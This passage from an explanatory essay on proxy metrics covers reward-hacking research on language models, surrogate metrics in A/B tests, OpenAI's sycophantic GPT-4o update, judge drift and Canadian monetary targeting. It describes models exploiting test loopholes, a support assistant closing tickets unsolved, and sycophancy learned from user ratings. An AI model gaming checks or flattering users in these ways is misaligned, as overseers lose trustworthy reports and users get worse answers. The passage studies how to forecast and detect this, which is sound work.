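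Distance from the base policy, usually measured as KL divergence, is the easiest signal to log. Suppose the base policy ends one answer in 50 with "feel free to ask", and the trained policy ends every answer that way but is otherwise the same. The divergence is log 50, or 3.9. Choosing the best of about 134 answers by true quality produces the same divergence. A limit on divergence therefore cannot rule out the useless habit without also ruling out the large improvement.

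### Predicting onset before a run starts

A team can try to forecast hacking if it has records of how hacking spread in earlier runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In the main environment, the prompt mentions that a function, run_tests(), will check the solution, but does not supply that function. The model can write its own weak version, pass it and earn full reward. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole.

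Deng and colleagues found that measuring how often a model hacks before training is not enough to forecast the onset of hacking. A model with a higher initial rate sometimes took longer to reach onset, and the same model could have very different onsets when they changed the learning rate, the order of the prompts or the number of answers per prompt. Repeated runs with identical settings also differed, because training reinforces only the answers the model happens to produce.

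SimHack leaves out the neural network and tracks three probabilities for each prompt: that the answer is correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities, works out how far each reward lies above or below the average for that prompt, and updates the probabilities for every prompt. A hack on one problem can therefore make hacks on others more likely. In simplified form, the update is

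new shift = (1 + A) × old shift + b

The shift is how much the log-odds of a hack relative to "something else" have changed since the start of training. A scales existing changes up or down, and b adds a new change. SimHack computes both from the answers just drawn, using weights it learns from the earlier runs. The full version also scales the update by the learning rate and smooths it over time.

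The initial hacking rate can matter less than how it changes during training. In an example with a single prompt, A and b are constant at 0.05 and 0.1, and the log-odds of a correct answer do not change. A hacking rate of 2% then grows to 7% after 10 steps and 36% after 20, and passes 50% at step 23. Halving the initial rate to 1% delays this only to step 25, while halving b delays it to step 33.

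Chance has the most influence while hacks are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is a hack, a training step with 256 answers has a 23% chance of containing at least one. With 1,024 answers, the chance rises to 64%, which fits the finding that sampling more answers per prompt can make hacking start earlier.

In their main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and predicted the onsets of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted and actual medians had a rank correlation of 0.85 across recipes. Estimating the median from five real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onsets vary so much between runs that five runs are too few for a reliable estimate.

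The average error is slightly too low, as it includes one recipe of the eight, with a lower learning rate, where both methods have an error of exactly zero. This is probably because hacking typically did not reach half of the answers before training ended, in which case the evaluation records the last step as the onset. The other seven recipes have an average error of 12.9%.

The ten small runs used about 133 GPU-hours and one run of the larger model used about 49, so the simulator saves training computation once a team compares three or more recipes. The simulator also needs starting probabilities, and obtaining them took 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or about a million from each starting model.

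Deng and colleagues used the forecasts to choose four prompt orders from a set they had designed to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the models wrote slightly more correct code before it began. Presenting easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Delaying hacking is useful if training can finish before it starts, but the model could still exploit the loophole in a longer run.

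### From planted faults to unknown ones

All of these tests involve faults that the researchers understood. CHERRL's grader had one large bias, a fixed bonus for a feature that a simple program could recognise. A real grader has many smaller biases, some of which reward things that usually improve answers. RHDA found the favoured words and phrases without a list of them, but some of its tools check for known kinds of shortcut, and all the planted shortcuts left visible traces in the text. An answer that earns a high score through a subtle medical error might leave no such trace.

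SimHack depends even more on knowing the loophole. Its training data come from a program that labels every answer as correct, a hack or something else. The program would label an unknown exploit as correct if it passed the hidden tests. Deng and colleagues also tested a loophole in which the model memorises the example tests, but they fitted the simulator to new runs with that loophole. They have therefore not shown that a simulator fitted to one loophole can predict another. The 11.3% error is evidence of how well SimHack predicts runs in which the model or training settings change but the loophole stays the same.

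Detectors trained on labelled hacks can also learn the wrong cues. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small model on records of agents working in a computer terminal. The hacks came from agents whose prompt encouraged them to cheat, but the records left out that prompt. The detector scored a random hack above a random honest record 95% of the time. With the agents' written reasoning removed and only their commands and the output left, that figure fell to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. A detector trained from scratch without the reasoning reached 76%. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it found 23% of the hacks, compared with 83% for the original detector with the full text. An agent that discovers a loophole during training may never write about it, so the lower figures are probably the safer guide to unknown hacks.

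Comparing early and late answers is therefore the method most likely to carry over, because it does not start from a fixed list of hacks. The specific onset steps and error rates are much less likely to carry over. A team can test its own detector by planting a bias without telling the people who built the detector, and by including runs with no planted bias to measure false alarms. Detecting a planted bias is still easier than finding a natural fault, but keeping it secret at least prevents the builders from tuning the detector to the answer.

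Even a reliable detector of this kind only finds changes in behaviour, so someone has to judge whether they are harmful. A team can do this by comparing expert scores from just before and just after the suspected onset, which takes far fewer gold labels than monitoring the whole run. The team should also label some answers at random steps, because the detector will miss any shortcut that does not show up in the log.

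## Checking proxy metrics in live products

In a live product, the optimiser is usually a team that tries out changes and keeps the ones that raise a metric. The team tries each change in an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which only some users get the change. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year. Most last two weeks or less. But companies care about slower outcomes, such as whether people still use the product in six months. So teams launch whatever raises a quick metric, such as clicks in the first week, and hope that the slower outcome improves too.

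### Why correlation across users misleads

An obvious check is whether users who score high on the quick metric also stay longer. They usually do, partly because having more free time makes people likelier to do both. Suppose an app has equal numbers of busy users and users with free time, and the team tries more sensational headlines.

| Users | Weekly clicks, old headlines | Weekly clicks, new headlines | Still active in six months, old | Still active in six months, new |
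|---|---|---|---|---|
| With free time | 20 | 22 | 80% | 77% |
| Busy | 5 | 7 | 40% | 37% |
| All | 12.5 | 14.5 | 60% | 57% |

Under either set of headlines, users who click more are also more likely to stay. Retention is 40 percentage points higher for users who click 15 more times, or about 2.7 points per click. At that rate, two extra clicks would raise retention by 5.3 points, but the new headlines lower it by 3.

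Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate (the medical term for a proxy outcome) that is associated with better outcomes, but makes the outcome itself worse. Adjusting for free time would not rule this out. Suppose each extra click raises retention by 0.5 points, because people who find something to read come back, but misleading headlines also lower it by 4 points through lost trust. With two extra clicks, the total effect is 2 × 0.5 − 4 = −3 points. Records from before the change would not show this loss of trust, because the old headlines did not mislead anyone.

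*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which drugs for irregular heartbeats won approval because they reduced the irregularities. Later studies found that the drugs increased the risk of cardiovascular death, but by then they had killed thousands of people.

### Comparing effects across experiments

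A better check uses past experiments that ran long enough to measure each change's effect on both the quick metric and the slow one. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike on average, so differences in free time no longer create a link between the metrics. If the changes that raised clicks most also raised retention most, clicks have been a useful guide to retention for changes of that kind.

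The two checks can give very different answers. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with no detectable tumour left after drug treatment later had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of the rest. But a treatment's effect on this tumour response explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events (95% confidence interval 0 to 25%). The figure was 85% in another group of breast cancer trials, where the surrogate was time to relapse or death and the outcome was overall survival. The link across patients was strong in both cases, so checking it alone would not have shown which surrogate was good.

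Buyse and colleagues think the most important reason for such failures may be that doctors respond to the surrogate. If they give stronger treatment to patients whose tumours remain, those patients catch up, and the first drug's advantage disappears. A company that sends discounts to inactive users could weaken the link between early activity and retention in the same way.

### How shared noise creates a false relationship

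An experiment estimates its effects on the proxy and the target metric from the same users. If the treatment group happens to get more of the keen users, clicks and retention will both be higher there, even if the change did nothing. Over many experiments whose true effects are small relative to the noise, these chance differences make the effects on clicks and retention look related.

Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, calculated the size of this distortion. Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. For experiments with n users, half of them in each group,

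covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + (4/n) × covariance across users

The same formula holds for variances, and the slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the effects on clicks. Suppose the true effects on clicks have a variance of 0.01 and a covariance of −0.002 with the effects on active days in a later month. The true slope is then −0.2, so changes that increase clicks tend to reduce active days. Suppose also that, across users, clicks have a variance of 100 and a covariance of +40 with active days.

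With 40,000 users in each experiment, 4/n is 0.0001, so noise adds 0.01 to the variance and 0.004 to the covariance. The estimated slope is (−0.002 + 0.004)/(0.01 + 0.01) = +0.1, which has the wrong sign.

| Users in each experiment | Slope between estimated effects |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | +0.35 |
| 40,000 | +0.10 |
| 400,000 | −0.15 |
| 4,000,000 | −0.19 |

Running more experiments of the same size does not help, because the slope still converges to the wrong value. The simplest correction Bibaut and colleagues propose is to subtract the noise. A company can estimate the covariance across users very precisely from its whole user base, multiply it by 4/n and subtract the result. In the example, this gives (0.002 − 0.004)/(0.02 − 0.01) = −0.2 again. The correction assumes that the covariance across users is about the same in every experiment. It is also unreliable when the experiments are very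 weak. With 4,000 users, the analyst has to recover a variance of 0.01 from a total of 0.11, which requires a great many experiments.

Bibaut and colleagues tested the correction on 96 comparisons at Netflix. When they cut each experiment to one million users, the slope was about 50% larger than with 15 million. Subtracting the noise reduced the typical error in the covariance by about 63%. They measured this error against the corrected estimate from the full experiments, so the reduction mainly shows that the method gives consistent answers at different sample sizes.

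Another remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then estimate the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on retention in the other. Both halves test the same change, but they contain different users, so their chance differences are independent. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) used this check on 15 Netflix tests, with clicks as the proxy and plays as the slower metric, and the slope hardly changed. Shared noise mattered little there because the effects on clicks varied about 12 times as much as their standard error. A team can measure the influence of noise in its own data by shuffling the treatment labels. The shuffled experiments have no real effects, so any slope between their estimates comes from noise. In the example above, that slope would be 40/100 = 0.4.

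### The best proxy depends on the size of the test

Even a strong relationship between true effects is of limited use if a single test can't measure the proxy well. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two considerations in one measure:

quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects)

Here r is the correlation between true effects on the proxy and on the slow metric. Suppose clicks have r = 0.6 and a noise ratio of 0.1, while completed articles have r = 0.9 but a noise ratio of 3. Clicks are the better proxy, at 0.57 against 0.45. With ten times as many users, the noise ratios fall to 0.01 and 0.3, and completed articles become the better proxy, at 0.79 against 0.60.

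A poor proxy is riskier in large experiments. Chou simulated changes that had no effect on the slow metric. Launching on the proxy alone produced more false launches as the experiments grew, because larger tests detect small proxy gains that don't carry over to the slow metric. When a test measures both metrics, Chou recommends using a weighted average of them. In the Netflix data, the best weight on clicks was 52% with 5 million users per group and about 10% with 25 million.

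### How often the sign reverses

Sigerson and colleagues' paper, published in August 2026, came out of a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. A reversal happens when a change helps in the short run but harms in the long run, or the other way round. Most of the experts did not regard reversals as a common problem, and thought the public literature overstates them because they make better stories.

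Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that Netflix's launch decisions at two weeks and at two months would have agreed 95% of the time, as reported in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. The 200 tests compared 1,098 new versions of recommendation algorithms with the existing ones. Zhang and colleagues predicted each user's 63-day average from the first 14 days, then checked whether the predicted and measured effects led to the same verdict (a significant gain, a significant loss or neither).

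The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the measured effects were not significant and a rule that always answered "neither" would have agreed 79% of the time. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used for the prediction, which makes agreement more likely. Teams using the early verdict would have launched only 65% of the versions that the full results supported launching, and 79% of their launches would have matched the full results. But none of those launches turned out significantly worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that shorter tests are probably worthwhile, since a team would need about 53% more of them to find the same gains and could run up to four times as many.

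Other companies report similar results. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) found no case among more than 500 later experiments at Google where the proxy and the long-term metric moved significantly in opposite directions. Other analyses in the paper did find such cases, but in under 1% of experiments. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024) found none for three common proxies at the video platform ShareChat.

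These counts include only statistically significant disagreements, and slow metrics rarely move significantly, so small reversals would be missed. Long-running experiments are also an unusual sample. Sigerson and colleagues point out that teams stop most tests with very large effects early, and that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce. Reversals seem to be rare, but at a rate of 0.5%, a company running 10,000 experiments a year would still have 50.

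### Two reversals in content ranking

The workshop's experts said reversals are more likely with aggressive charging in games, some pricing tests, and changes to content quality or relevance. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on an earlier workshop, gives details of two cases involving quality.

Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the ranking formula that push down content such as clickbait. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how much less active they were.

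YouTube made the opposite change and lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the holdout, a group of users that YouTube had kept on the old ranking. A team that judged by activity after two or three weeks would have wrongly dropped Facebook's quality terms and abandoned YouTube's demotion.

A plausible reason is that people react to a headline immediately but take much longer to change their opinion of a product. When Microsoft's search engine Bing deliberately showed some users less relevant results, those users put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

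Suppose a change raises activity by 0.4% immediately, but also causes a loss that grows towards 1%, with half the remaining loss arriving every six months. After one month the loss is 0.11%, so a test shows a gain of 0.29%. After two months the gain is 0.19%, and it becomes a loss after about four and a half months. Netflix's comparison of two weeks with two months would have missed this reversal.

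### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 used a quick metric, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as a training reward. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings were a reasonable proxy for quality on earlier models' answers. But users can also favour answers that agree with them, and training on the ratings encouraged more of those answers.

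OpenAI published two accounts of the problem. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), attributes it to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, from 2 May, adds that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also included changes to memory and to the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they might have made the model more sycophantic, which testing them one at a time could not have detected.

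When OpenAI decided to launch, it gave good offline evaluations and A/B results more weight than expert testers' unease, which it later described as the wrong call. The testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, as some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

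Neither account gives figures from the A/B test or reports a later fall in use, so it isn't clear that a longer test of the same metrics would have revealed the problem. A direct measure of sycophancy would have been more likely to reveal it, and OpenAI said it would add one to its launch checks. It also promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to let volunteers try some models early.

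The company also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This is closer to what the company wants, but long-term satisfaction is slow to observe, so a training run has to use a quick prediction of it, which is another proxy.

### Keeping a holdout

The most direct check on a series of launches is a holdout group of users who receive none of them for months or years. Zito and colleagues found this the best tool for validating a proxy, provided the group is held out of every launch the team based on that proxy. The holdout also measures the combined effect of changes that each looked harmless alone.

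The holdout group, which doesn't get the launches, has to be large enough to detect a loss that matters. If 60% of users are still active after six months, the standard deviation for one user is 0.49. Detecting a difference of 0.3 percentage points at 5% significance with 80% power then requires a holdout group of (2.8 × 0.49/0.003)², or about 210,000 users, if the group that gets the launches is much larger.

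Suppose the effects of a team's 20 launches on the quick metric predict a total gain of 2 points in retention, but the holdout shows a gain of 0.8, with a standard error of 0.11. Part of the shortfall would appear even with a perfect proxy, because a team that launches the changes with the best results also selects the luckiest ones. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, avoid this winner's curse by using some of a test's users to choose which version to launch and the others to estimate its effect. They applied the method to 123 past tests at Netflix and estimated that a new launch rule would raise the total gain in the slow metric by 33%. Netflix then adopted the rule.

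Engineers have to maintain the old version for a holdout, and users who stay on it miss any real improvements. A holdout also measures only the combined effect of many launches, so it can't identify which one was harmful. The experts at the 2026 workshop still thought that even a few long experiments were usually worth running despite these drawbacks, since there is no other way to validate a quick metric.

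### Re-estimating the relationship

Each long experiment adds another pair of effects. Zito and colleagues refit their proxy every five or six months and test it on experiments not used in the fit. The relationship between a proxy and the outcome it stands for can weaken over time. Buyse and colleagues report that in advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival across 10 early trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained 46%. They attribute the decline to the growing number of treatments available after the disease progresses.

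A team can use the tests for a changed slope described earlier to compare recent experiments with older ones, but it should correct for shared noise first. In the example with headlines and active days, increasing the number of users per experiment from 40,000 to 400,000 changes the uncorrected slope from +0.10 to −0.15, even though the true relationship stays the same.

Most teams have too few long experiments to estimate a complicated relationship between quick and slow metrics. An index that combines ten quick metrics needs at least ten long experiments, and many more for a precise estimate. According to Sigerson and colleagues, it is often hard to improve on the short-run version of the slow metric, such as using activity in the first week to predict activity in six months.

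### Launches outside the range

Past experiments also give a rough estimate of the risk that a change which improves the proxy will harm the outcome it stands for. Suppose the corrected slope is 0.5, and true effects on retention scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. A change that raises the proxy by 0.2 is then predicted to raise retention by 0.1 points, one standard deviation above zero, so it has about a 16% chance of lowering retention. For a change that raises the proxy by 0.1, the chance is 31%.

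Hsiao and Parast developed a more flexible version for medical trials. For each treatment group, they fit an average curve relating the surrogate to the outcome, and they use past studies to estimate how much the curves vary from study to study. They then simulate many possible curves for the new study and count how often the treatment is harmful. The method allows the curve to change in the new study, but it assumes that the new study differs from the old ones only as much as they differed from each other.

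That assumption fails for a new kind of change. In the straight-line example, a change that raised the proxy by 2, ten times as much as the first one, would appear almost certain to help, because its predicted effect is ten standard deviations above zero. But past experiments may not have tested the line anywhere near that point. Data on large losses is especially scarce, because teams usually stop those tests before they can measure the slow metric.

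A change can also raise the proxy in a way that earlier experiments didn't test. One participant in the 2026 workshop gave the example of a team that finds a link between activity at 7 days and at 60 days, then starts sending notifications every 7 days. Activity at 7 days rises, but the earlier experiments give no evidence that activity at 60 days will too. Past tests of notifications may likewise be no guide to the effects of a change to ranking.

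The team should therefore record what kind of change each past experiment made, as well as its results. If a proposed launch has no close precedent, or belongs to an area with known reversals, such as content quality, the team should not count the proxy's prediction as evidence of a long-term gain. It can still launch the change to most users, but it should keep a random group on the old version until it has measured the slow metric.

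## Finding the cause of a break

Suppose a company's support assistant used to solve 95 problems for every 100 tickets it closed, and now solves 70. An alarm on this ratio would detect the drop but not identify its cause. The assistant may have learned to close tickets without solving the problems. The ticketing software may have started to count expired tickets as closed. A new product may have brought problems that the usual fixes don't solve. Or employees may be splitting one problem into several tickets because their bonuses now depend on the count.

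The break could therefore have come from the optimised system, the measuring instrument, the outside world, or people's response to being judged on the proxy. Retraining the assistant would not fix a problem caused by the software or the bonuses, so the company needs comparisons in which only one of these four possible causes can differ.

Running a fixed set of old ticket records through the current software checks the measuring instrument. Because the records stay the same, a count that differs from the earlier one means the software has changed.

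To check the assistant, it sends a random half of today's tickets to a saved copy of the old version, so that both versions face the same customers and software. Suppose the old version now solves 88 problems per 100 closed tickets and the new one solves 70. Then 18 points of the 25-point fall come from the change in the assistant, and 7 come from something that affects both versions. With 200 closed tickets for each version, the 95% confidence interval for the 18 points runs from about 10 to 26, so even a small trial can identify a cause this large.

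If the software passed its check, the other 7 points could come from the new product or from ticket splitting. The new product is the more likely cause if the ratio also fell in departments where the ticket count has no consequences. If it fell only where bonuses depend on the count, employees are probably splitting tickets in response to the bonus. Comparing departments gives weaker evidence than the trial of the two assistants, because departments differ in other ways unless the company assigns the bonuses at random.

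### Frozen items for a changing judge

Ticketing software always gives the same count for the same records, but a judge model is noisier and may change at any time. In *Who Drifted*, Li proposes an anchor method that runs the check on old records continuously.

Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside a collection of items that people have scored. These are the anchors, and their human scores never change. At a regular interval, such as every fifth item, the current judge re-scores an anchor chosen at random. The product has no influence on the anchors, so a lasting change in the difference between the judge's scores and the human ones can come only from the judge. Li rescales this difference to lie between 0 and 1:

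g = (judge score − human score + 1) / 2

One e-process, the betting account described earlier, already monitors the judge's scores of new outputs. A second one bets that g has moved away from its starting average, with a separate account for each scoring criterion and each direction. Suppose the starting average was 0.50 and a stricter judge now gives 0.55 to answers that people scored 0.70. Then g = 0.425, and an account that bets on lower scores with a stake of 2 grows by a factor of 1 + 2 × (0.50 − 0.425) = 1.15. With two directions, five criteria and a 10% allowance for false alarms, the threshold is 2 × 5/0.1 = 100. The account reaches it after 33 such readings, which takes 165 items if every fifth item is an anchor. Real gaps vary and the first stakes are small, so the typical delay for a stricter prompt was longer in Li's tests, at 370 items.

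A stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, so the product alarm may go off before the anchor alarm. The method therefore waits for a guard window of W items before attributing the change to the product. If the anchor alarm goes off before the window closes, the method attributes the change to the judge.

Li tested the method on 1,498 assistant answers and 1,498 summaries, all with human ratings. Each run was a stream of 1,200 items with a change at item 300. The judge re-scored one of 200 anchors at every fifth item, and W was 300.

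| Change to the judge | Items | Attributed to the judge | Blamed on the product | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer version | Answers | 60 of 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Newer version | Summaries | 50 of 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Stricter prompt | Answers | 110 of 120 | 10 | 0 |
| Stricter prompt | Summaries | 120 of 120 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for the newer version are weak evidence that the method identifies the cause correctly, because that version is more lenient and could hardly trigger the product monitor. The stricter prompt is a better test. In the 120 runs on answers, the method identified the product as the cause 10 times with a guard window of 300 items and 29 times with a window of 50.

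Too few anchors give false reassurance that the judge hasn't changed. In a simulation with a harsher judge, Li used 50 anchors and re-scored one at every twentieth item. The product monitor usually reacted long before the anchors did, and the method wrongly attributed the break to the product in 98 of 120 runs.

Li also ran rolling z-tests, a common way to monitor a judge, on the same anchor readings. The z-tests raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged answer streams and 67% of the unchanged summary streams, compared with 3% of each for the anchor e-process.

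When the judge and the product both change, the method reports "judge" by design, because a changed judge makes the product's scores untrustworthy. In 53 of the 110 correct verdicts on answers, the product had also become worse, so a team that only repaired the judge would have missed the decline. The method also pools all topics, so it may miss a judge that changed on only one, such as computer code. If the company's idea of a good answer changes, the old human scores become the wrong standard, and someone has to label the anchors again.

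The anchors can be used to detect only changes in the judge, which is a more serious limit for detecting decoupling. If training has led the assistant to write answers that an unchanged judge overrates, the judge will still give the anchors the same scores. Finding that problem requires new human labels on current answers.

### Monetary targets from 1975

People's response to a proxy is the hardest cause to isolate, and monetary policy provides the best-known attempt. By the late 1970s the seven largest Western economies, along with Australia and Switzerland, had targets for the growth of money or credit, according to Argy, Brennan and Stevens (1989), in *Monetary Targeting*. Money growth was the proxy, and what the central banks mainly wanted was low inflation. The two are linked by an identity:

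money growth + velocity growth = inflation + growth in real output

Velocity is the number of times a year that a unit of money pays for final output. If velocity is constant and output grows by 2.5% a year, reducing money growth from 10% to 5% reduces inflation from 7.5% to 2.5%. But if velocity starts to grow by 5% a year at the same time, inflation stays at 7.5%.

Goodhart was writing about Britain, which had loosened its controls on bank lending in 1971. M3, a broad measure of money that includes most bank deposits, then grew by as much as 25% a year in 1972 and 1973, and higher interest rates alone did not stop the boom. The Bank of England already used money as an internal guide, but Britain had no public target for M3 until July 1976, a year after Goodhart's conference paper. His remark was therefore about relationships that had failed when officials relied on them for control, before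 there was any public target.

Canada is a cleaner example because it hit its targets. In late 1975 the Bank of Canada announced that M1 (cash and chequing deposits at the main banks) should grow by 10–15% in 1976. It had chosen this measure because M1 was closely linked to national spending in past data and responded to interest rates. The Bank then lowered the range in most years. Argy and colleagues record only one miss up to 1980, by a tenth of a percentage point. Inflation fell at first, but by the early 1980s it was above 10% again.

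M1 had stopped measuring the money that people used for spending. From the mid-1970s, banks helped large firms keep less in chequing accounts, for example by moving their balances into interest-bearing accounts overnight. Households followed in 1979, when banks began calculating interest on savings accounts daily, which made it worthwhile to move money out of chequing accounts even for a few days. Before that, banks had paid interest only on the month's lowest balance, so a salary that stayed in a savings account for three weeks earned nothing. In 1981 banks added savings accounts that allowed cheques, and M1 did not include these accounts.

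The Cleveland Fed's *Canada's Money Targeting Experiment* (1998) cites an estimate that these shifts amounted to 28% of M1 by 1982. M1 grew by only 0.1% in the year to the third quarter of 1982. Taken at face value, such slow growth was a reason to lower interest rates, even though inflation was still high. The Bank dropped the target in November.

### Did targeting break the link?

The new accounts weakened the link between M1 and inflation, but this doesn't explain why banks introduced them. The timing may have been a coincidence. Canadian banks copied cash management from American ones, and credit unions were the first to offer both kinds of daily-interest account. Deposits at credit unions did not count towards M1, so they had no reason to evade the target. The main banks had to match the new accounts or lose customers. Freedman (2005), a former deputy governor of the Bank of Canada,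 also attributes the end of the target to financial innovation.

Alternatively, the target itself may have given banks a reason to innovate. When M1 grew too fast, the Bank raised interest rates, which reduced demand for loans. Banks could avoid this by moving deposits out of M1. A single bank would gain little from doing so, but the Cleveland Fed notes that six large banks dominated the system and could have acted together.

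Lucas (1983), in *Financial Innovation and the Control of Monetary Aggregates*, tested the economist Nicholas Kaldor's 1970 hypothesis that controlling a measure of money raises its velocity. Canada suited the test because it had no limits on deposit interest and no major change in bank regulation during the period. An equation fitted to data up to early 1976 predicted too much M1 in every one of the next 26 quarters. After allowing for interest rates, velocity grew by about 0.47% a quarter before the monetary targets and 1.1% afterwards, a difference that adds up to about 19% over seven years.

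Lucas then modelled the ratio of M1 to interest-bearing bank deposits, using income and interest rates. The model that fitted 1962–1975 failed for 1977–1982, so he added a measure of monetary control, average M1 growth over the last 20 quarters minus average growth over the last five. This measure had no significant effect before the targets and a strong one afterwards. With it included, the estimated ease of switching between the two kinds of deposit was 2.9 in the earlier period and 3.1 in the later one, compared with 4.4 in the later period without it. Lucas concluded that targeting had helped to cause the rise in velocity.

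The test is less convincing than it looks, because the measure of control comes from M1 itself. Suppose customers leave M1 only because credit unions start offering better accounts. M1 growth slows, so the measure of control rises, and the ratio of M1 to other deposits falls. The regression would show the same link even if the central bank had done nothing. Lucas also chose the 20- and 5-quarter averages because they gave the best results, and the later period has only 21 quarters.

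The timing of a break can also help identify its cause. In *The Search for a Stable Money Demand Equation*, Duprey (1980) fitted an equation for US M1 to data up to mid-1974. The equation overpredicted M1 by $2 billion in the next quarter and by $62 billion by late 1979. These errors began before the Federal Reserve started announcing targets in March 1975. However, the Federal Reserve had been following internal ranges for money and credit since 1970, and those could have affected banks through interest rates.

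The direction of a break also helps to identify its cause. If banks and customers evade a limit on money, the targeted measure should grow too slowly for the amount of spending in the economy, as M1 did in Canada. But in Britain, the targeted version of M3 grew much faster than spending in the mid-1980s. In the United States, the velocity of M1 fell after rising for two decades. Australia's M3 exceeded its projection after deregulation allowed banks to win business back from other lenders. Evasion does not explain these last three cases well, while deregulation and new kinds of account can explain breaks in either direction. Argy and colleagues attribute most of the shifts to innovation and deregulation. The exception is Switzerland, where exchange-rate expectations had disturbed the demand for M1.

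The earlier stability may have depended on regulation. Jonson and Rankin (1986), in *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, describe how this could happen. When governments cap interest rates, banks ration loans in tight periods, so deposits and spending fall together, then rise together when rationing ends. Removing the caps can weaken this correlation whether or not anyone targets the money supply.

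Innovation and deregulation are therefore the better-supported explanation for most of the breaks. Targeting may still have contributed in Canada, since holding M1 down meant higher interest rates, which made idle balances more expensive to keep. The long-run link also seems to have survived. In *Two illustrations of the quantity theory of money reloaded*, Gao, Kulish and Nicolini found that money growth, inflation and interest rates in a group of OECD countries still behave much as the quantity theory predicts once the analysis isolates changes of policy regime.

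### Targeted and untargeted measures of money

Comparing targeted measures of money with untargeted ones in the same country could separate the effect of targeting from that of the wider economy. In *The stability of money demand functions*, Andersen (1985) estimated equations for seven large countries. According to Jonson and Rankin's summary, the measure each central bank targeted had a different relationship with the economy from the untargeted measures. They take this as a sign that people responded differently to targeted money.

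The untargeted measure serves as a control group, showing how much the relationship would have changed without targeting. Suppose an equation's typical error grows from 1% to 4% for the targeted measure and from 1% to 2% for the untargeted one. If outside events affected both equally, they account for one percentage point of the targeted measure's increase, and targeting accounts for the other two.

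That assumption is doubtful for measures of money. The measures could already have differed before targeting began, so the comparison needs data from before and after. Central banks also didn't choose their targets at random. The Bank of Canada wanted a measure that responded strongly to interest rates, and such a measure would have been less stable than others when rates rose, even without a target.

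The control group can also receive what the targeted group loses. Most of the money that left Canada's M1 went into deposits that counted towards M2, a broader measure that includes M1. M2 tracked inflation better than M1 during those years. We would expect this if targeting had damaged M1, but also if new accounts had moved money from one part of M2 to another.

Andersen's main purpose was to find out what happens when people hold more or less money than they want. He deals only superficially with financial innovation, and warns that his estimates may be biased because changes in the supply of money are hard to separate from changes in demand. His comparison is therefore only suggestive evidence of a response to targeting.

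### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert E. Lucas gave a general reason to expect such breaks. People's decisions depend on what they expect policymakers to do, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

Suppose households keep $10 less in chequing accounts for each percentage point they expect next quarter's interest rate to be above normal. Under the central bank's old policy, 90% of any rise lasts into the next quarter, so a one-point rise today goes with $9 less in chequing accounts. Under a new policy, only 30% lasts, so the same rise goes with $3 less. An analyst who has only interest rates and account balances will see the slope between them shrink by two-thirds and find a structural break, even though households respond to their expectations exactly as before.

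The critique is consistent with some relationships surviving a change of policy. Jonson and Rankin point out that people may not find it worth changing their habits in response to a small policy change. A series of small changes can eventually make a new habit worthwhile, and innovation can make it easier to adopt. A proxy that survived mild pressure may therefore still fail under strong pressure.

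### Testing for super-exogeneity

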